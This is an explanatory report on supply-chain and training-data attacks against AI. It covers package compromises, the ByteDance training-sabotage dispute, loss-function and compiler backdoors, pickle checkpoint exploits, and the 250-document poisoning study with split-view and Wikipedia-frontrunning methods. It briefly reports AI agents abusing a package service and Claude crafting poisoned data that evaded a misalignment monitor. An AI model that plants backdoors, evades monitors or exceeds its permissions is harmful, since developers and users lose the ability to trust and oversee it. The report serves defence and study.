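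Pinning only delays the decision whether to trust a new release. A developer who updated the pins at 11:00 on 24 March would have recorded the hash of the malware. PyPI therefore suggests a "cooldown", a setting that makes the installer ignore anything published recently, for example in the last three days. Three days would have been long enough in March, when PyPI blocked the packages within hours. A cooldown can delay urgent security fixes, so it needs an exception for those. It also only works if somebody else finds the malware first, and in March the malware was found because of a bug.

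Labs can go further and let their clusters install packages only from an internal copy of PyPI that their security staff control. This service also needs protection. In the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident of July 2026, AI agents under test abused a package service.

Short-lived publishing credentials would have made the next step of the attack harder. PyPI's Trusted Publishers system lets a project register its build workflow in advance. When the workflow runs, it proves its identity to PyPI and gets a token that soon expires. LiteLLM's old token stayed valid until someone cancelled it, so the thieves could choose when to use it. With a short-lived token, they would have had to act almost at once or take over the workflow itself. LiteLLM adopted Trusted Publishers after the attack.

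Discarding a build machine after each job would have stopped Stawinski and Khan from waiting on it for other people's credentials, but it would have done little against the compromised Trivy, which needed only the few minutes of a single job. The better defence against a compromised scanner is to scan and publish on separate machines, so that the scanner cannot read a publishing token. LiteLLM's *v1.83.0*, the first release after the attack, came from a rebuilt pipeline with isolated environments and temporary credentials.

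SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a framework for recording a package's provenance. Its first build level requires only that a record exists. The second requires a hosted build service to create and sign the record. The third also requires the service to isolate builds from each other and keep the signing key away from the commands a project runs during its build. This prevents a malicious build step from forging its own record.

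The March releases came from the attackers' computer, so they could not have carried a genuine record from LiteLLM's build service. An installer that required one would have rejected them. LiteLLM later announced that it was adding SLSA provenance, which lets users check that a release came from the company but protects them only if they make that check.

### What a signature cannot prove

To sign a package, its publisher computes the file's hash and processes it with a secret key. Users check the result with a matching public key. In outline:

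file = Build(source, tools)

signature = Sign(key, hash(file))

A valid signature shows that someone with access to the key signed the file. Checking it would have exposed a file swapped between the publisher and the user. But the signature is computed only from the finished file, so it can't reveal tampering with the source or build tools. If an attacker adds malware during the build, the server hashes and signs the malicious file, and every user's check succeeds.

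On 21 October 2026, LiteLLM's release pipeline "built, signed and published" a malicious version 1.107.0, in LiteLLM's words. LiteLLM had rebuilt that pipeline after the first attack in March.

*The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026) traces the attack to a key that an employee accidentally published in May. The company noticed the mistake and removed the key from view but never cancelled it. On 10 October, an attacker used it to enter an experimental system for AI coding agents. The system held a GitHub token belonging to the owner of LiteLLM's whole GitHub organisation, although the agents only needed to propose changes. Giving the system only that permission, in line with the principle of least privilege, would have limited the damage.

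The attacker then stole tokens from two engineers and tried to make the release pipeline fetch its code from a malicious repository. The repository's approval rules blocked the change, so the attacker used the owner's token to switch them off. A release normally needed approval from an account tied to a physical device in LiteLLM's office. Earlier that week, the company had relaxed this rule to speed up releases, so that any engineer could approve a release another engineer had started. The attacker used one stolen token to start the release and the other to approve it. PyPI froze the malicious package after about 1 hour and 40 minutes.

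LiteLLM replaced its signing key two days after the attack. In November it moved to keyless signing, in which the build system gets a temporary certificate for each release, so there is no stored key to steal. This is a sensible improvement, but it would not have stopped the October release, because the attacker was running the genuine pipeline, which would have received a certificate.

SLSA provenance might have helped a careful user, because the code came from the wrong repository. But if the provenance record named only the official release workflow, and not the code that the workflow downloaded, it would have looked normal.

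Comparing the package with its source is a stronger check. After March, LiteLLM audited its earlier releases by comparing the published files with the code on GitHub. The same comparison would have exposed both malicious versions, since neither matched LiteLLM's source code. Several independent parties can also build a package from the same source and check whether they get identical files, so an attacker would have to compromise all of their build servers.

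Developers can sign models much as they sign packages. In April 2025, the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, released version 1.0 of a tool that hashes every file in a model and signs the list of hashes. If an attacker used a stolen Hugging Face token to overwrite a company's published model, anyone who checked the signature would notice.

The signature would not help if the training environment had been compromised. A model trained on poisoned data from a hacked supplier would still get a valid signature, because the company did produce it. Rebuilding the model independently is not much of a remedy, because large training runs are hard to repeat exactly. Someone who downloads a signed model can be confident about which company released it, but still has to rely on that company's controls over its data, code and staff.

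## The ByteDance sabotage case and altered training code

Insiders can alter training code without getting past a firewall or compromising a package, because their work already gives them access to it. In October 2024 ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, confirmed that it had dismissed an intern for interfering with model training. Former colleagues later accused him of altering the software their experiments ran on for almost five months. They mostly accused him of ruining experiments, but researchers have shown that someone with similar access could put a backdoor in a model that seems to train normally.

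### What ByteDance confirmed and denied

On 18 October 2024, messages in several WeChat groups claimed that malicious code had spread to more than 8,000 training chips and that losses might exceed tens of millions of dollars, according to ChinaTalk's *ByteDance Intern Suxtnets 8000 GPUs*. Yicai's *[Fact Check] TikTok Owner ByteDance Confirms Intern Sabotaged AI Model Training* mentions another rumour, that the intern had used malware linked to the model-sharing site Hugging Face.

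ByteDance replied the next day in a statement that Futurism quotes. It said the intern had "maliciously interfered with the model training tasks" of a research project in its commercial technology team. It denied any effect on its commercial projects, online business or large models. It also called the reported damage exaggerated, but gave no figure of its own.

In an internal notice of 5 November, ByteDance said the attacks took place in June and July 2024 and that the intern was unhappy with how the team divided its resources, according to iFeng's *被字节开除的实习生、北大博士田柯宇，在世界模型领域创业* (2026). Company insiders said ByteDance decided to sue because he had repeatedly denied the attacks and blamed another intern. It sought 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million) in damages, 20,000 yuan in expenses and a public apology, TechNode (2024) reported.

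The court found that the intern, Tian Keyu, had broken his contract. It ordered him to pay 500,000 yuan and forfeit his internship wages, but rejected the larger claim and the demand for an apology, according to iFeng's *被字节开除实习生田柯宇创业估值2亿美元 投毒事件双方说法分歧* (2026). ByteDance's appeal was still pending in October 2026.

### Two accounts of the sabotage

Tian said in a podcast on 12 October 2026 that another intern had been stopping colleagues' jobs, so he had GPT write a program that froze or stopped that intern's jobs. Yang (2026), in *字节前实习生田柯宇回应“模型投毒”*, quotes him as saying he did this about five times in about ten days. He rejects the word "poisoning" and denies touching anyone else's experiments.

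Less than 13 hours later, former colleagues published a very different account on GitHub, which five of them signed. They include lead authors of two ByteDance projects, the image generator LlamaGen and the video generator Goku. They say the sabotage began in March 2024 with LlamaGen and moved to Goku after April, as ByteDance put more GPUs into video. The table lists the main changes they allege, as described in Huxiu's *田柯宇发誓，说谎会“终生研究受挫”* (2026) and *AI创业，道德有价值吗？* (2026).

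| Part of training | Normal purpose | What the colleagues say Tian did |
|---|---|---|
| Text encoder | Turns a caption into numbers that the image model can use | Added random noise to its weights, then rescaled them so their overall size looked normal |
| Data sampler | Shuffles the data in an order fixed by a seed | Replaced the seed with the current time, so nobody could repeat a run |
| Gradient clipping | Shrinks updates that are too large | Doubled the updates but kept the logged values normal |
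| Optimiser | Adjusts the weights to reduce the error | Reversed the adjustment, so the error grew |
| Communication | Keeps the GPUs in step | Made a process skip a synchronisation on rare occasions, which froze the whole job |

These faults would have looked like ordinary failures. The colleagues found four files named 18, 19, 20 and 21, which they link to chances of 1 in 2^18 to 1 in 2^21 that a process would skip a synchronisation. If one altered machine ran eight processes, each synchronising ten times per training step with a 1 in 2^20 chance of skipping each time, the job would freeze about once every 13,000 steps, or every seven hours at two seconds a step. Large runs fail at least that often anyway. Huxiu cites Meta's Llama 3, whose training stopped unexpectedly 419 times in 54 days, about once every three hours.

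Engineers in Beijing, Shanghai and Seattle worked in shifts around the clock to find the cause. The colleagues say Tian attended the debugging meetings and changed his code based on what the engineers planned to check next.

On 30 July, a team member noticed altered PyTorch code on one machine. Its login records listed only the machine's owner and Tian, who said he had wanted to study the code. The next day the team found the other files in Tian's personal directory.

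The colleagues' account is detailed, and some of them have staked their reputations on it, but it comes from one side of a bitter dispute. ByteDance has confirmed deliberate interference in June and July, but not the earlier attack on LlamaGen or most of the technical details. Huxiu points out that stopping one person's jobs would not explain code that covertly skews training. If the files are genuine, this seriously weakens Tian's version. He had not responded to the new allegations when the articles appeared.

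Tian's access was ordinary for a researcher in his position. He led a project that used more than a thousand GPUs, and people who debug large training runs often need to patch PyTorch. According to the colleagues, the group's shared storage let members change files in each other's directories. The company's security team was watching for break-ins and leaks, but nobody was checking whether one researcher was spoiling another's experiment. An anonymous report, *Ethical Challenges Related to the NeurIPS 2024 Best Paper Award*, adds that the altered PyTorch files were inside containers that Git did not track. A review of the team's own code would therefore have missed the changes.

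The colleagues also accuse Tian of faking progress on his own project. They say the image model he gave them to test was really PixArt, an open-source model, and that he packaged it so others couldn't inspect the code. Huxiu notes that they have published no technical evidence for this. A team can guard against this kind of substitution by recording the hash of each checkpoint and having someone outside the project load that exact file for testing.

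### How loading a checkpoint can run code

The anonymous report alleges that Tian also created "login backdoors through checkpoints". It gives no details, but there is a fairly simple way to make a checkpoint run code.

PyTorch has traditionally saved checkpoints with pickle, Python's general format for storing objects. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding those objects, and some of the instructions call functions by name. This is useful for complicated objects, but the function can also be one that runs a system command. An attacker can put such an instruction in a file that also contains real weights. When the victim loads the file, the command runs with the training job's permissions, and the model then works as usual. The command might copy credentials or edit the installed libraries in the ways the ByteDance team described.

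Hugging Face's safetensors format removes this risk by storing only arrays of numbers and a short description of each. In January 2025, PyTorch 2.6 made the default a restricted loading mode that accepts only approved types of object. In earlier versions, this mode had a flaw, CVE-2025-32434, that let a malicious file run code anyway. Weights loaded by either method can still contain a backdoor in the numbers themselves.

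### A backdoor in the loss computation

Sabotage that makes training fail will eventually attract attention. *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (2021), by Eugene Bagdasaryan and Vitaly Shmatikov, describes a less noticeable attack. The attacker changes the code that computes the loss, the measure of error that training reduces, and can thereby control what the model learns.

For an input x with correct answer y, ordinary training lowers the loss ℓ(x, y). The altered code lowers a combined loss instead:

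L = a · ℓ(x, y) + b · ℓ(x*, y*)

Here x* is a copy of the input with the attacker's trigger added, and y* is the answer the attacker wants. The code makes these copies in memory during training, so inspecting every file in the dataset would not reveal the attack. It also chooses the weights a and b automatically so that the model learns both tasks well. The attacker doesn't need to access the training data or the finished model, or to see the code run.

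In one experiment, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov gave an image classifier a backdoor that a single pixel could trigger. The classifier gave the attacker's answer for 99% of images with the trigger, while its accuracy on normal images fell only from 69.1% to 68.9%. In another experiment, a model that judged film reviews learned to call a review positive if it mentioned the director Ed Wood. The trigger required no special symbol, so a reviewer could set off the backdoor by accident.

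These models were tiny by current standards. Computing a second loss also slows training, which engineers might notice in a large run, although the attacker can reduce the delay by waiting until the model is nearly trained. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov proposed a defence that compares the operations in each loss computation with a trusted list. This suits a final training run better than research code, which changes too often to keep the list up to date.

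### Compilers

Even clean source code may produce a compromised program. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, explained how in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. A compiler turns source code into a program that a computer can run. Thompson described altering one so that, whenever it compiled the Unix login program, it added a password he knew. The login program's source stayed clean, but anyone who read the compiler's source could still find the change. So he added a second change that made the compiler copy both changes into any new version of itself that it compiled. He could then delete them from the source, and every later compiler would still have them.

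Machine-learning developers also use compilers, which turn a model's calculations into faster code for a particular chip. *ImpNet* (2022), by Eleanor Clifford and colleagues, showed that a malicious compiler could add a backdoor that was absent from both the training data and the original model. Simin Chen, Jinjun Peng and colleagues got the same result with unaltered official compilers in *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model* (2025).

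Their attack exploits rounding. Computers store most numbers with limited precision, so the order of additions can change the result. In 32-bit arithmetic, (1 + 100,000,000) − 100,000,000 gives 0, because the 1 is lost to rounding in the first step, while 1 + (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) gives 1. Compilers reorder and combine operations to save time, which usually changes results much less than in this example. Chen and colleagues built models in which these small differences mattered only when a trigger was present. The trigger did nothing before compilation, but afterwards it produced the attacker's answer every time in tests with six models, three compilers and two kinds of hardware. Leading backdoor detectors missed the attack.

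They also examined 100 of the most popular models on Hugging Face and found natural triggers in 31, meaning inputs for which compilation could change the model's answer without anyone having planned it. Developers should therefore run their safety tests on the compiled model that users will get. The tested model would then match the released one, although a tester who doesn't know the trigger would probably still miss a planted backdoor.

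Thompson's problem has a partial solution, which David Wheeler called diverse double-compiling. An auditor compiles the suspect compiler's source with an independent compiler, uses the result to compile the same source again, and compares the output with the suspect compiler. A match shows that the suspect compiler corresponds to its source, assuming the independent compiler doesn't contain the same trick. The comparison works because compilers, unlike large training runs, can be made to produce identical results each time.

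### What undetectable backdoors mean for inspection

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), by Shafi Goldwasser, Michael Kim, Vinod Vaikuntanathan and Or Zamir, proves limits on how well even careful examination of a finished model can protect against these problems. The paper considers a client who pays an outside company to train a model and then checks the result.

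Their more general construction works for any model, and uses the same kind of digital signature that publishers put on software packages. The company adds a small signature checker to the client's model h:

h*(x) = the attacker's answer, if x contains a valid signature; otherwise h(x)

The attacker, who has the secret key, can hide a signature in tiny changes to almost any input. A client who can only send inputs and read the answers will not find an input on which h* and h differ, because that would require forging a signature. The proof assumes that secure digital signatures exist, as does most of modern cryptography. But a client who can read the model's weights might notice the signature checker.

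The other construction hides the backdoor even from a client who has all the weights and the training data. It applies to random Fourier features, a method that draws a set of random numbers and then trains a simple model on top of them. A dishonest company draws those numbers from a slightly different distribution, which contains the backdoor, and does the rest of the training honestly. To tell the two distributions apart, the client would have to solve a problem called continuous learning with errors. Cryptographers believe this is hard because a fast solution would give a fast quantum algorithm for well-studied problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Goldwasser and colleagues give a similar result for a simple neural network with one hidden layer, under a different assumption.

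If the proof's cryptographic assumptions hold, no efficient inspection method can catch every backdoor in every kind of model. The proof does not show that every backdoor is undetectable, or that backdoors in large language models are. Inspection is still worth doing, if only because a clumsy attacker may leave obvious signs.

This is a strong argument for securing the training process. In the second construction, the attack happens when the company draws its random numbers. The client could prevent it by helping to choose the seed and checking that a standard generator produced the numbers, which is far easier than searching the finished model. It may also be possible to remove backdoors without finding them. Goldwasser and other colleagues showed that this is possible for some simple classes of function in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2024), but nobody has extended the guarantee to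 large language models.

### Checking a training run afterwards

An auditor can check a training run by repeating parts of it. In proof of learning, which Hengrui Jia and colleagues proposed in 2021, the developer regularly saves checkpoints and logs the data order and settings used between them. The auditor picks some of the checkpoints, repeats the training from each one to the next, and compares the result with the checkpoint the developer saved.

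Spot checks work much better against persistent tampering than against a single change. Suppose a run has 1,000 segments and the auditor replays 50. If someone tampered with only one segment, the chance of choosing it is 5%. With ten altered segments, the chance of choosing at least one rises to about 40%. Altered library code that acts throughout the run would affect every segment, so even one replay could expose it if the auditor used a clean copy of the library. Replaying with the altered PyTorch could reproduce the same wrong result.

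Repeating 5% of the main pretraining phase of the 32-billion-weight Olmo model would take about 49,000 GPU-hours. Each checkpoint, with its weights and optimiser state, would need roughly 384 gigabytes, so 1,000 would need about 384 terabytes. A large lab could do this for an important model, but probably not for every experiment.

The harder problem is that replaying a training run seldom gives exactly the same result, even when no one has cheated, because different GPUs add numbers in different orders and the rounding differences grow as training continues. Auditors therefore have to accept results that are only close, and in 2022 Rui Zhang and colleagues exploited this tolerance to forge training records that passed the check.

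*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) describes proof of training data, in which a developer convinces an auditor that particular data produced a model. The developer commits to the random seed before training, so it can't try many seeds and keep a convenient one. The auditor also checks the model's loss on a batch reportedly used between two checkpoints, which should be unusually low at the second checkpoint because models briefly retain information about recent training data. This check takes far less computation than replaying the training, and in experiments with small language models, the combined checks caught every attack then known against proof of learning.

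The memory test is good at revealing that a developer left out a lot of the data it declared, but it is much weaker at detecting a few undeclared examples, because the model would still remember the declared data. A backdoor may need very few examples, so an auditor worried about one would still have to replay the segment of training that used them.

Newer methods try to make replays exact. Megha Srivastava, Simran Arora and Dan Boneh (2024) had the trainer compute at higher precision, round the results and log which way it rounded in borderline cases. An auditor who followed the log got identical weights on three types of NVIDIA GPU. The largest model they tested had 117 million weights, less than 1% of Olmo's size. *Verde* (2025), from the company Gensyn, fixes the order of arithmetic operations and has several providers run the same job. If their results differ, a referee finds the first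 operation on which they disagree and recomputes only that. The method works only if at least one provider is honest, and the client pays for the whole job more than once.

A cryptographic proof could remove the need for a replay. In 2024, Kasra Abbaszadeh and colleagues built a system that proves each training step was done correctly without revealing the data. For a model with 10 million weights, generating the proof took 15 minutes per step, and checking the finished proof took 130 milliseconds. At that speed, proving a frontier training run is infeasible.

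Hardware attestation is much cheaper. A chip with a secret key from its manufacturer hashes the software that starts on it and signs the result. An auditor can then check that a job started on a genuine chip with approved software. NVIDIA's H100 supports this when paired with a suitable processor. If the approved software included the whole container, attestation could have revealed an altered PyTorch before the job began, but not changes made while it was running. Attestation also depends on the key staying secret. In *TEE.fail* (2025), academic researchers with physical access to servers used equipment costing less than $1,000 to extract keys from recent Intel and AMD systems, and could then forge attestations. An insider in the data centre may have that access.

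All of these methods compare a run with what the developer declared, so if the declared code contains the malicious loss computation, an exact replay will reproduce the backdoor.

### Review, permissions and logs

Somebody therefore has to check the code before it runs. Under two-person review, a second engineer must approve each change before it enters the training code. To help in a case like ByteDance's, the rule has to cover the installed libraries as well as the team's own repository. The cluster can enforce it by starting only containers whose signatures and SLSA provenance show that a build system made them from approved code, and by making the libraries inside them read-only.

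Reviewers miss problems, especially in complicated numerical code, so they should also ask for tests with known answers. For example, clipping a gradient of size 10 to a limit of 1 should return a gradient of size 1, so a version that secretly doubled the result would fail the test by returning one of size 2. Running such tests on each machine, with the libraries installed there, would catch many simple alterations, though an attacker who knew about the tests could write code that gave correct results during them.

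Researchers who patch PyTorch several times a day would reasonably object to waiting for review each time. A lab could let them work freely on a separate cluster and require review for any run that might lead to a release. The two reviewers also need to be independent. At LiteLLM, an attacker with two stolen tokens could both start a release and approve it.

Separate write permissions limit what one person can damage. The LlamaGen team relied on a text encoder from another project, and its training recovered only after someone downloaded a fresh copy of the encoder. A read-only file with a recorded hash would have made the alleged tampering harder to carry out and quicker to find. Researchers can still read each other's files, so the lab keeps most of the savings from shared storage.

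Companies also have to revoke access when people no longer need it. In a separate Beijing case, a company moved an engineer's department to a new cluster and told staff there to stop using the old one, but his login still worked. In September 2024 he used it to start deleting another department's files, including its models and training data. The command ran for more than 17 hours and affected about 89 terabytes, according to Sina's *北京首例“破坏人工智能模型刑事案件”宣判* (2026). A court sentenced him to five years and ten months in prison for damaging a computer system.

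Login records gave the ByteDance team its suspect, but file dates were useless as evidence because, according to the colleagues, Tian had reset them. An administrator may be able to edit ordinary logs in the same way. In a tamper-evident log, each entry's hash also covers the hash before it:

h_n = hash(h_(n−1), entry n)

In a hash-chained log, changing an old entry changes every later hash. Someone with full control of the log could recalculate them all, so the system should regularly send the latest hash to a machine that the cluster's administrators cannot alter. Investigators can then tell whether anyone rewrote the earlier entries. They still have to work out which of thousands of legitimate-looking logins and code changes caused the damage. An attacker who shares an account with colleagues may never appear in the log under their own name.

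## The 250-document data poisoning experiment

Researchers used to assume that to poison a model through public web pages, an outsider would have to supply a fixed percentage of its training data, which for a large model means a vast amount of text. In October 2025, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute (a government research body) and the Alan Turing Institute (Britain's national institute for data science and AI) published an experiment in which 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models of very different sizes. The backdoor was harmless, and it is still unclear how far the result applies to dangerous ones.

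### Training 72 models

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights. They trained each model on about 20 tokens per weight, a ratio that earlier research had found makes the best use of a given amount of computing. This came to 12 billion tokens for the smallest model and 260 billion for the largest. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on twice as much text, to test whether the amount of clean data mattered independently of model size.

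The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training data. They tried each amount with eight combinations of model and dataset and used three random seeds in each case, for a total of 72 models.

The trigger was the word "SUDO" in angle brackets. Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then 400 to 900 random tokens. A model that learned the pattern would write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise. Anthropic suggests that someone could put such a trigger on a website to make models useless when they read the page. The team chose gibberish largely because they could measure it in a freshly pretrained model. Many other backdoors, such as one that makes a model write insecure code, only show up reliably after fine-tuning.

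Their measure was perplexity, which is high when a text consists of tokens that the model considered unlikely. For N tokens with probabilities p_1 to p_N:

perplexity = exp(−(ln p_1 + … + ln p_N) / N)

A perplexity of 20 means the model was about as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. The team took 300 excerpts of clean text, had each model continue them with and without the trigger, and compared the results. An increase in perplexity of more than 50 meant the writing was noticeably worse.

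Models of all four sizes reliably learned the backdoor when trained with 250 poisoned documents, but none did with 100. With 250, the trigger raised perplexity by about 240 in the smallest model and by roughly 400 to 500 in the others by the end of training. With 500, the perplexity curves for the four sizes nearly coincided.

In the runs with 250 documents, the 2-billion-weight model began to respond to the trigger about 45% of the way through training, after seeing roughly 110 poisoned documents. The two larger models began to respond at 55% to 60%, after roughly 140 to 150 poisoned documents, and the smallest at about 75%, after roughly 190. The number of poisoned documents needed was not quite constant, but it did not grow with the size of the model, and the smallest model needed the most.

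Souly and colleagues got similar results with a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German. To save computation, they resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion weights, from its halfway point. They varied the share of poisoned examples from 0.1% to 5%, and the backdoor's success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had been trained on. Packing many poisoned examples into one batch (the group of examples used for a single update of the weights) made each one less effective. The team suspects that a model needs a certain number of separate updates to learn the behaviour.

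The researchers' fine-tuning experiments tested an attack closer to a real danger. They trained Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 had little effect on the attack's success, and the pattern was the same when they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public service. But this attack requires access to the fine-tuning data, which is usually private.

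### What a constant number does to the attacker's costs

The average poisoned document in the main experiment had 1,680 tokens. That is more than the recipe suggests, perhaps because the models split random text into smaller pieces than the software that generated it. The shares work out as follows:

250 × 1,680 = 420,000 poisoned tokens

420,000 / 12 billion = 0.0035% for the smallest model

420,000 / 260 billion = 0.00016% for the largest model

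About one token in 29,000 was poisoned in the smallest model's data, and one in 619,000 in the largest model's. Zhang and colleagues (2024) had assumed an attacker who controlled 0.1% of the data. The last column of the table shows how many documents of the same length it would take to reach 0.1%.

| Model's weights | Training tokens | Share taken up by 250 documents | Documents needed for 0.1% |
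|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 7,100 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | 24,000 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 83,000 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 155,000 |

If attackers need to poison a certain percentage of the training data, a larger dataset makes their work harder. Poisoning 0.1% of a 6-trillion-token mix like Olmo 3's would take about 3.6 million documents. If they need a fixed number of documents, a larger dataset may help them, because a developer who collects text from more websites gives them more places to plant poisoned documents.

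Anthropic argued that the finding was nevertheless not very useful to attackers, whose main difficulty is getting any of their text into a dataset. It pointed out that an attacker who could guarantee the inclusion of one page could always make that page longer. This argument is reasonable if the attacker needs a few thousand documents' worth of text, but less convincing if they need millions, since a developer would be unlikely to accept a web page with billions of tokens.

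Vasilios Mavroudis and Chris Hicks of the Alan Turing Institute, who co-wrote the study, were more worried. They wrote that an attacker could fairly easily create 250 poisoned Wikipedia articles, The Independent reported. Writing the articles would be easy, but Wikipedia's editors usually remove vandalism within minutes, so the attacker would also have to time the articles to be collected as training data before they were removed.

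### How planted text could enter a dataset

Two years earlier, *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) described two ways to poison a dataset without having to guess what data its makers would collect.

One attack exploits web pages that change after a dataset lists them. Many image datasets are lists of web addresses with captions, and each user downloads the images separately, often years later. By then, some of the domain names have expired, and an attacker can buy one and serve a different image from the old address. The researchers call this split-view poisoning because the dataset's maker and its later users see different things. In 2023, $60 a year would have bought control of at least 0.01% of LAION-400M, about 40,000 images. Older datasets are more vulnerable, but even on the day COYO-700M came out, less than $1,000 would have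 bought the domains behind 0.1% of its images.

Carlini and colleagues bought some of these domains, served no images from them and logged the requests. They counted more than 800 dataset downloads that they could have poisoned. In a simulation on their own machines, they replaced 1,000 of LAION-400M's images and trained a model on the altered dataset. The model misclassified the targeted image in 60% of their attempts.

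The other method, frontrunning, works on sites that people can edit only briefly before someone reverses the change. Developers don't usually collect Wikipedia page by page. They download a snapshot, which Wikipedia was making on the 1st and 20th of each month by going through its articles in a fixed order. An attacker could estimate when the process would reach a given article from the previous snapshot:

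expected time = start of this snapshot + (time the article was reached last time − start of the last snapshot)

These predictions were usually right to within about 30 minutes. An attacker could make an edit shortly before the expected time, and the snapshot would keep it even if an editor reversed it soon afterwards. Carlini and colleagues estimated that this would work for 6.5% of the articles in the English Wikipedia, and for up to 25% in some other languages. They didn't expect anyone to poison that many articles, because Wikipedia limits how fast people can edit and bans abusers. An attacker who needs only 250 documents would have to poison far fewer.

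The researchers looked for past split-view attacks on two of the datasets and found none. The only suspicious domain belonged to a speculator showing advertisements. More recently, *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) found that planted text can also get into realistic web-crawl pipelines.

### Does the result apply to dangerous backdoors?

The UK AI Security Institute's *Examining backdoor data poisoning at scale* mentions theft of sensitive data among the things a backdoor might make a model do, but the pretraining experiments tested only backdoors that made models produce gibberish or switch languages. Stealing data would be more complicated than producing gibberish, because an agent would have to recognise that it has access to something valuable, use its tools correctly and send the data to the right place, preferably without alerting the user. Learning this might take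 many more examples, or examples that are much harder to write. Anthropic notes that earlier researchers found it more difficult to plant backdoors that affect code or bypass safety training.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) makes the same objection, and adds that the largest model in the study was much smaller than frontier models. The models were also trained on relatively little data for their size. Souly and colleagues used at most about 40 tokens per weight, while Olmo 3's data mix comes to nearly 190 per weight for the larger Olmo 3 model. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) found that sensitivity to two kinds of poison, gibberish and unexpected French, changed with model size and over the course of training. A number that holds for one backdoor and one training recipe may therefore not hold for others.

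It is also unclear whether a backdoor from pretraining would survive post-training, which Souly and colleagues didn't test. When they continued to train the Pythia model on clean data, the language-switching backdoor slowly weakened, at a rate that depended on how they had planted it. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) gives stronger reason to doubt that a backdoor would survive. Its experiments used text planted in public discussions to make models favour one name over another. About 40% of the effect survived instruction tuning in a model with 65 million weights, but less than 15% did in models with 709 million and 1.3 billion.

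These models were tiny, however, and their bias was always active, so instruction tuning had many chances to correct it. A backdoor that activates only on a rare trigger might be more durable. Hubinger and colleagues found in 2024 that backdoors were more likely to persist in larger models, although they planted theirs after pretraining. The evidence on whether backdoors persist is mixed.

The experiment is evidence that a few bad documents can matter even among billions of good ones, contrary to a common reassurance. The fine-tuning results also support this, and the behaviour in those tests was harmful. However, the experiment does not show that 250 documents would be the number needed to make a frontier model steal data.

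### Screening and its limits

Developers already discard much of the data they collect, including duplicates and low-quality pages, and may use an AI model to look for harmful content. Souly and colleagues put their poisoned documents straight into the training data, so their experiment doesn't show how many would have got past such filters. The filters might well have removed pages that end in hundreds of random tokens.

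Suppose that a filter catches a proportion p of the poisoned documents and that the attacker needs 250 to get through. The attacker must then plant

250 / (1 − p)

documents. A filter that catches 90% raises the number to 2,500. That is more work, but the amount still doesn't depend on the size of the dataset. If the attacker finds a style of writing that the filter always misses, p falls to zero.

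For web text, the filter can be strict, because deleting some clean pages does little harm. Finding out whether an attack has taken place is much harder. If 260 billion tokens came from 260 million documents and the filter wrongly flagged one in a thousand, investigators would have to look for 250 poisoned documents among 260,000 clean ones.

Screening is also used on fine-tuning data. A particular concern there is emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow kind of bad example starts to misbehave much more widely. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) describes a screening model that judges, for each row of a dataset, whether training on many similar rows would contribute to misalignment.

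Two studies from late 2026 found problems with this kind of screening. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) told Anthropic's model Claude to write training data that would misalign a small research model and still pass a monitor similar to those the company uses in production. Claude could practise against the monitor, and with enough attempts it succeeded, mostly by hiding the behaviour in fiction and role-play. The researchers had deliberately given Claude an advantage, and Anthropic has other defences. An outsider would normally have no copy of the monitor to practise on, so labs have good reason to keep their filters secret.

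In the other study, *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found that clean data can make a poison stronger, which suggests that judging examples one at a time may be the wrong approach. In one experiment, they told a model to answer only in German and had it write lists of numbers for a user called Michael. They then fine-tuned an ordinary copy of the model on 5,000 of these lists, and it never answered in German. When they added 100,000 lists that the ordinary model had written for other users, the resulting model answered 72% of prompts from Michael in German, and none from other users.

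None of the lists contained any German, but models can pick up traits from apparently unrelated data if another copy of the same model wrote it. Clarke and colleagues think the clean lists helped the model associate the trait with the name Michael rather than with the number task. The name and the task always appeared together in the poisoned data, while the clean data showed the task without the trait.

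A developer who tested the 5,000 lists by training a model on them alone would have concluded that they were harmless. By contrast, extra clean data made little difference in the study by Souly and colleagues, and it has weakened a poison in some other experiments. Clarke and colleagues tested only a small image classifier and the fine-tuning of two small language models, so nobody knows how often data that seems harmless alone becomes harmful in the mixtures used for large training runs. Still, their result means that developers need to test the mixture they will actually use, as well as its parts.

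### Hashes, source records and write access

Hashes can stop split-view poisoning. The dataset's maker records the hash of each item when first collecting it, and users discard any download that doesn't match. Six of the datasets that Carlini and colleagues studied now include such hashes. This check also discards usable data, because websites often resize or compress their images, which changes the hash. Of 3.3 million images in a dataset from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched the original exactly. A hash that tolerates resizing and compression would accept these images, but attackers can design a poisoned image that it would also accept.

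A lab that keeps its own copy of everything it collects avoids most of this loss. Hashes don't help against frontrunning, because the malicious edit is already in the snapshot when the lab collects it.

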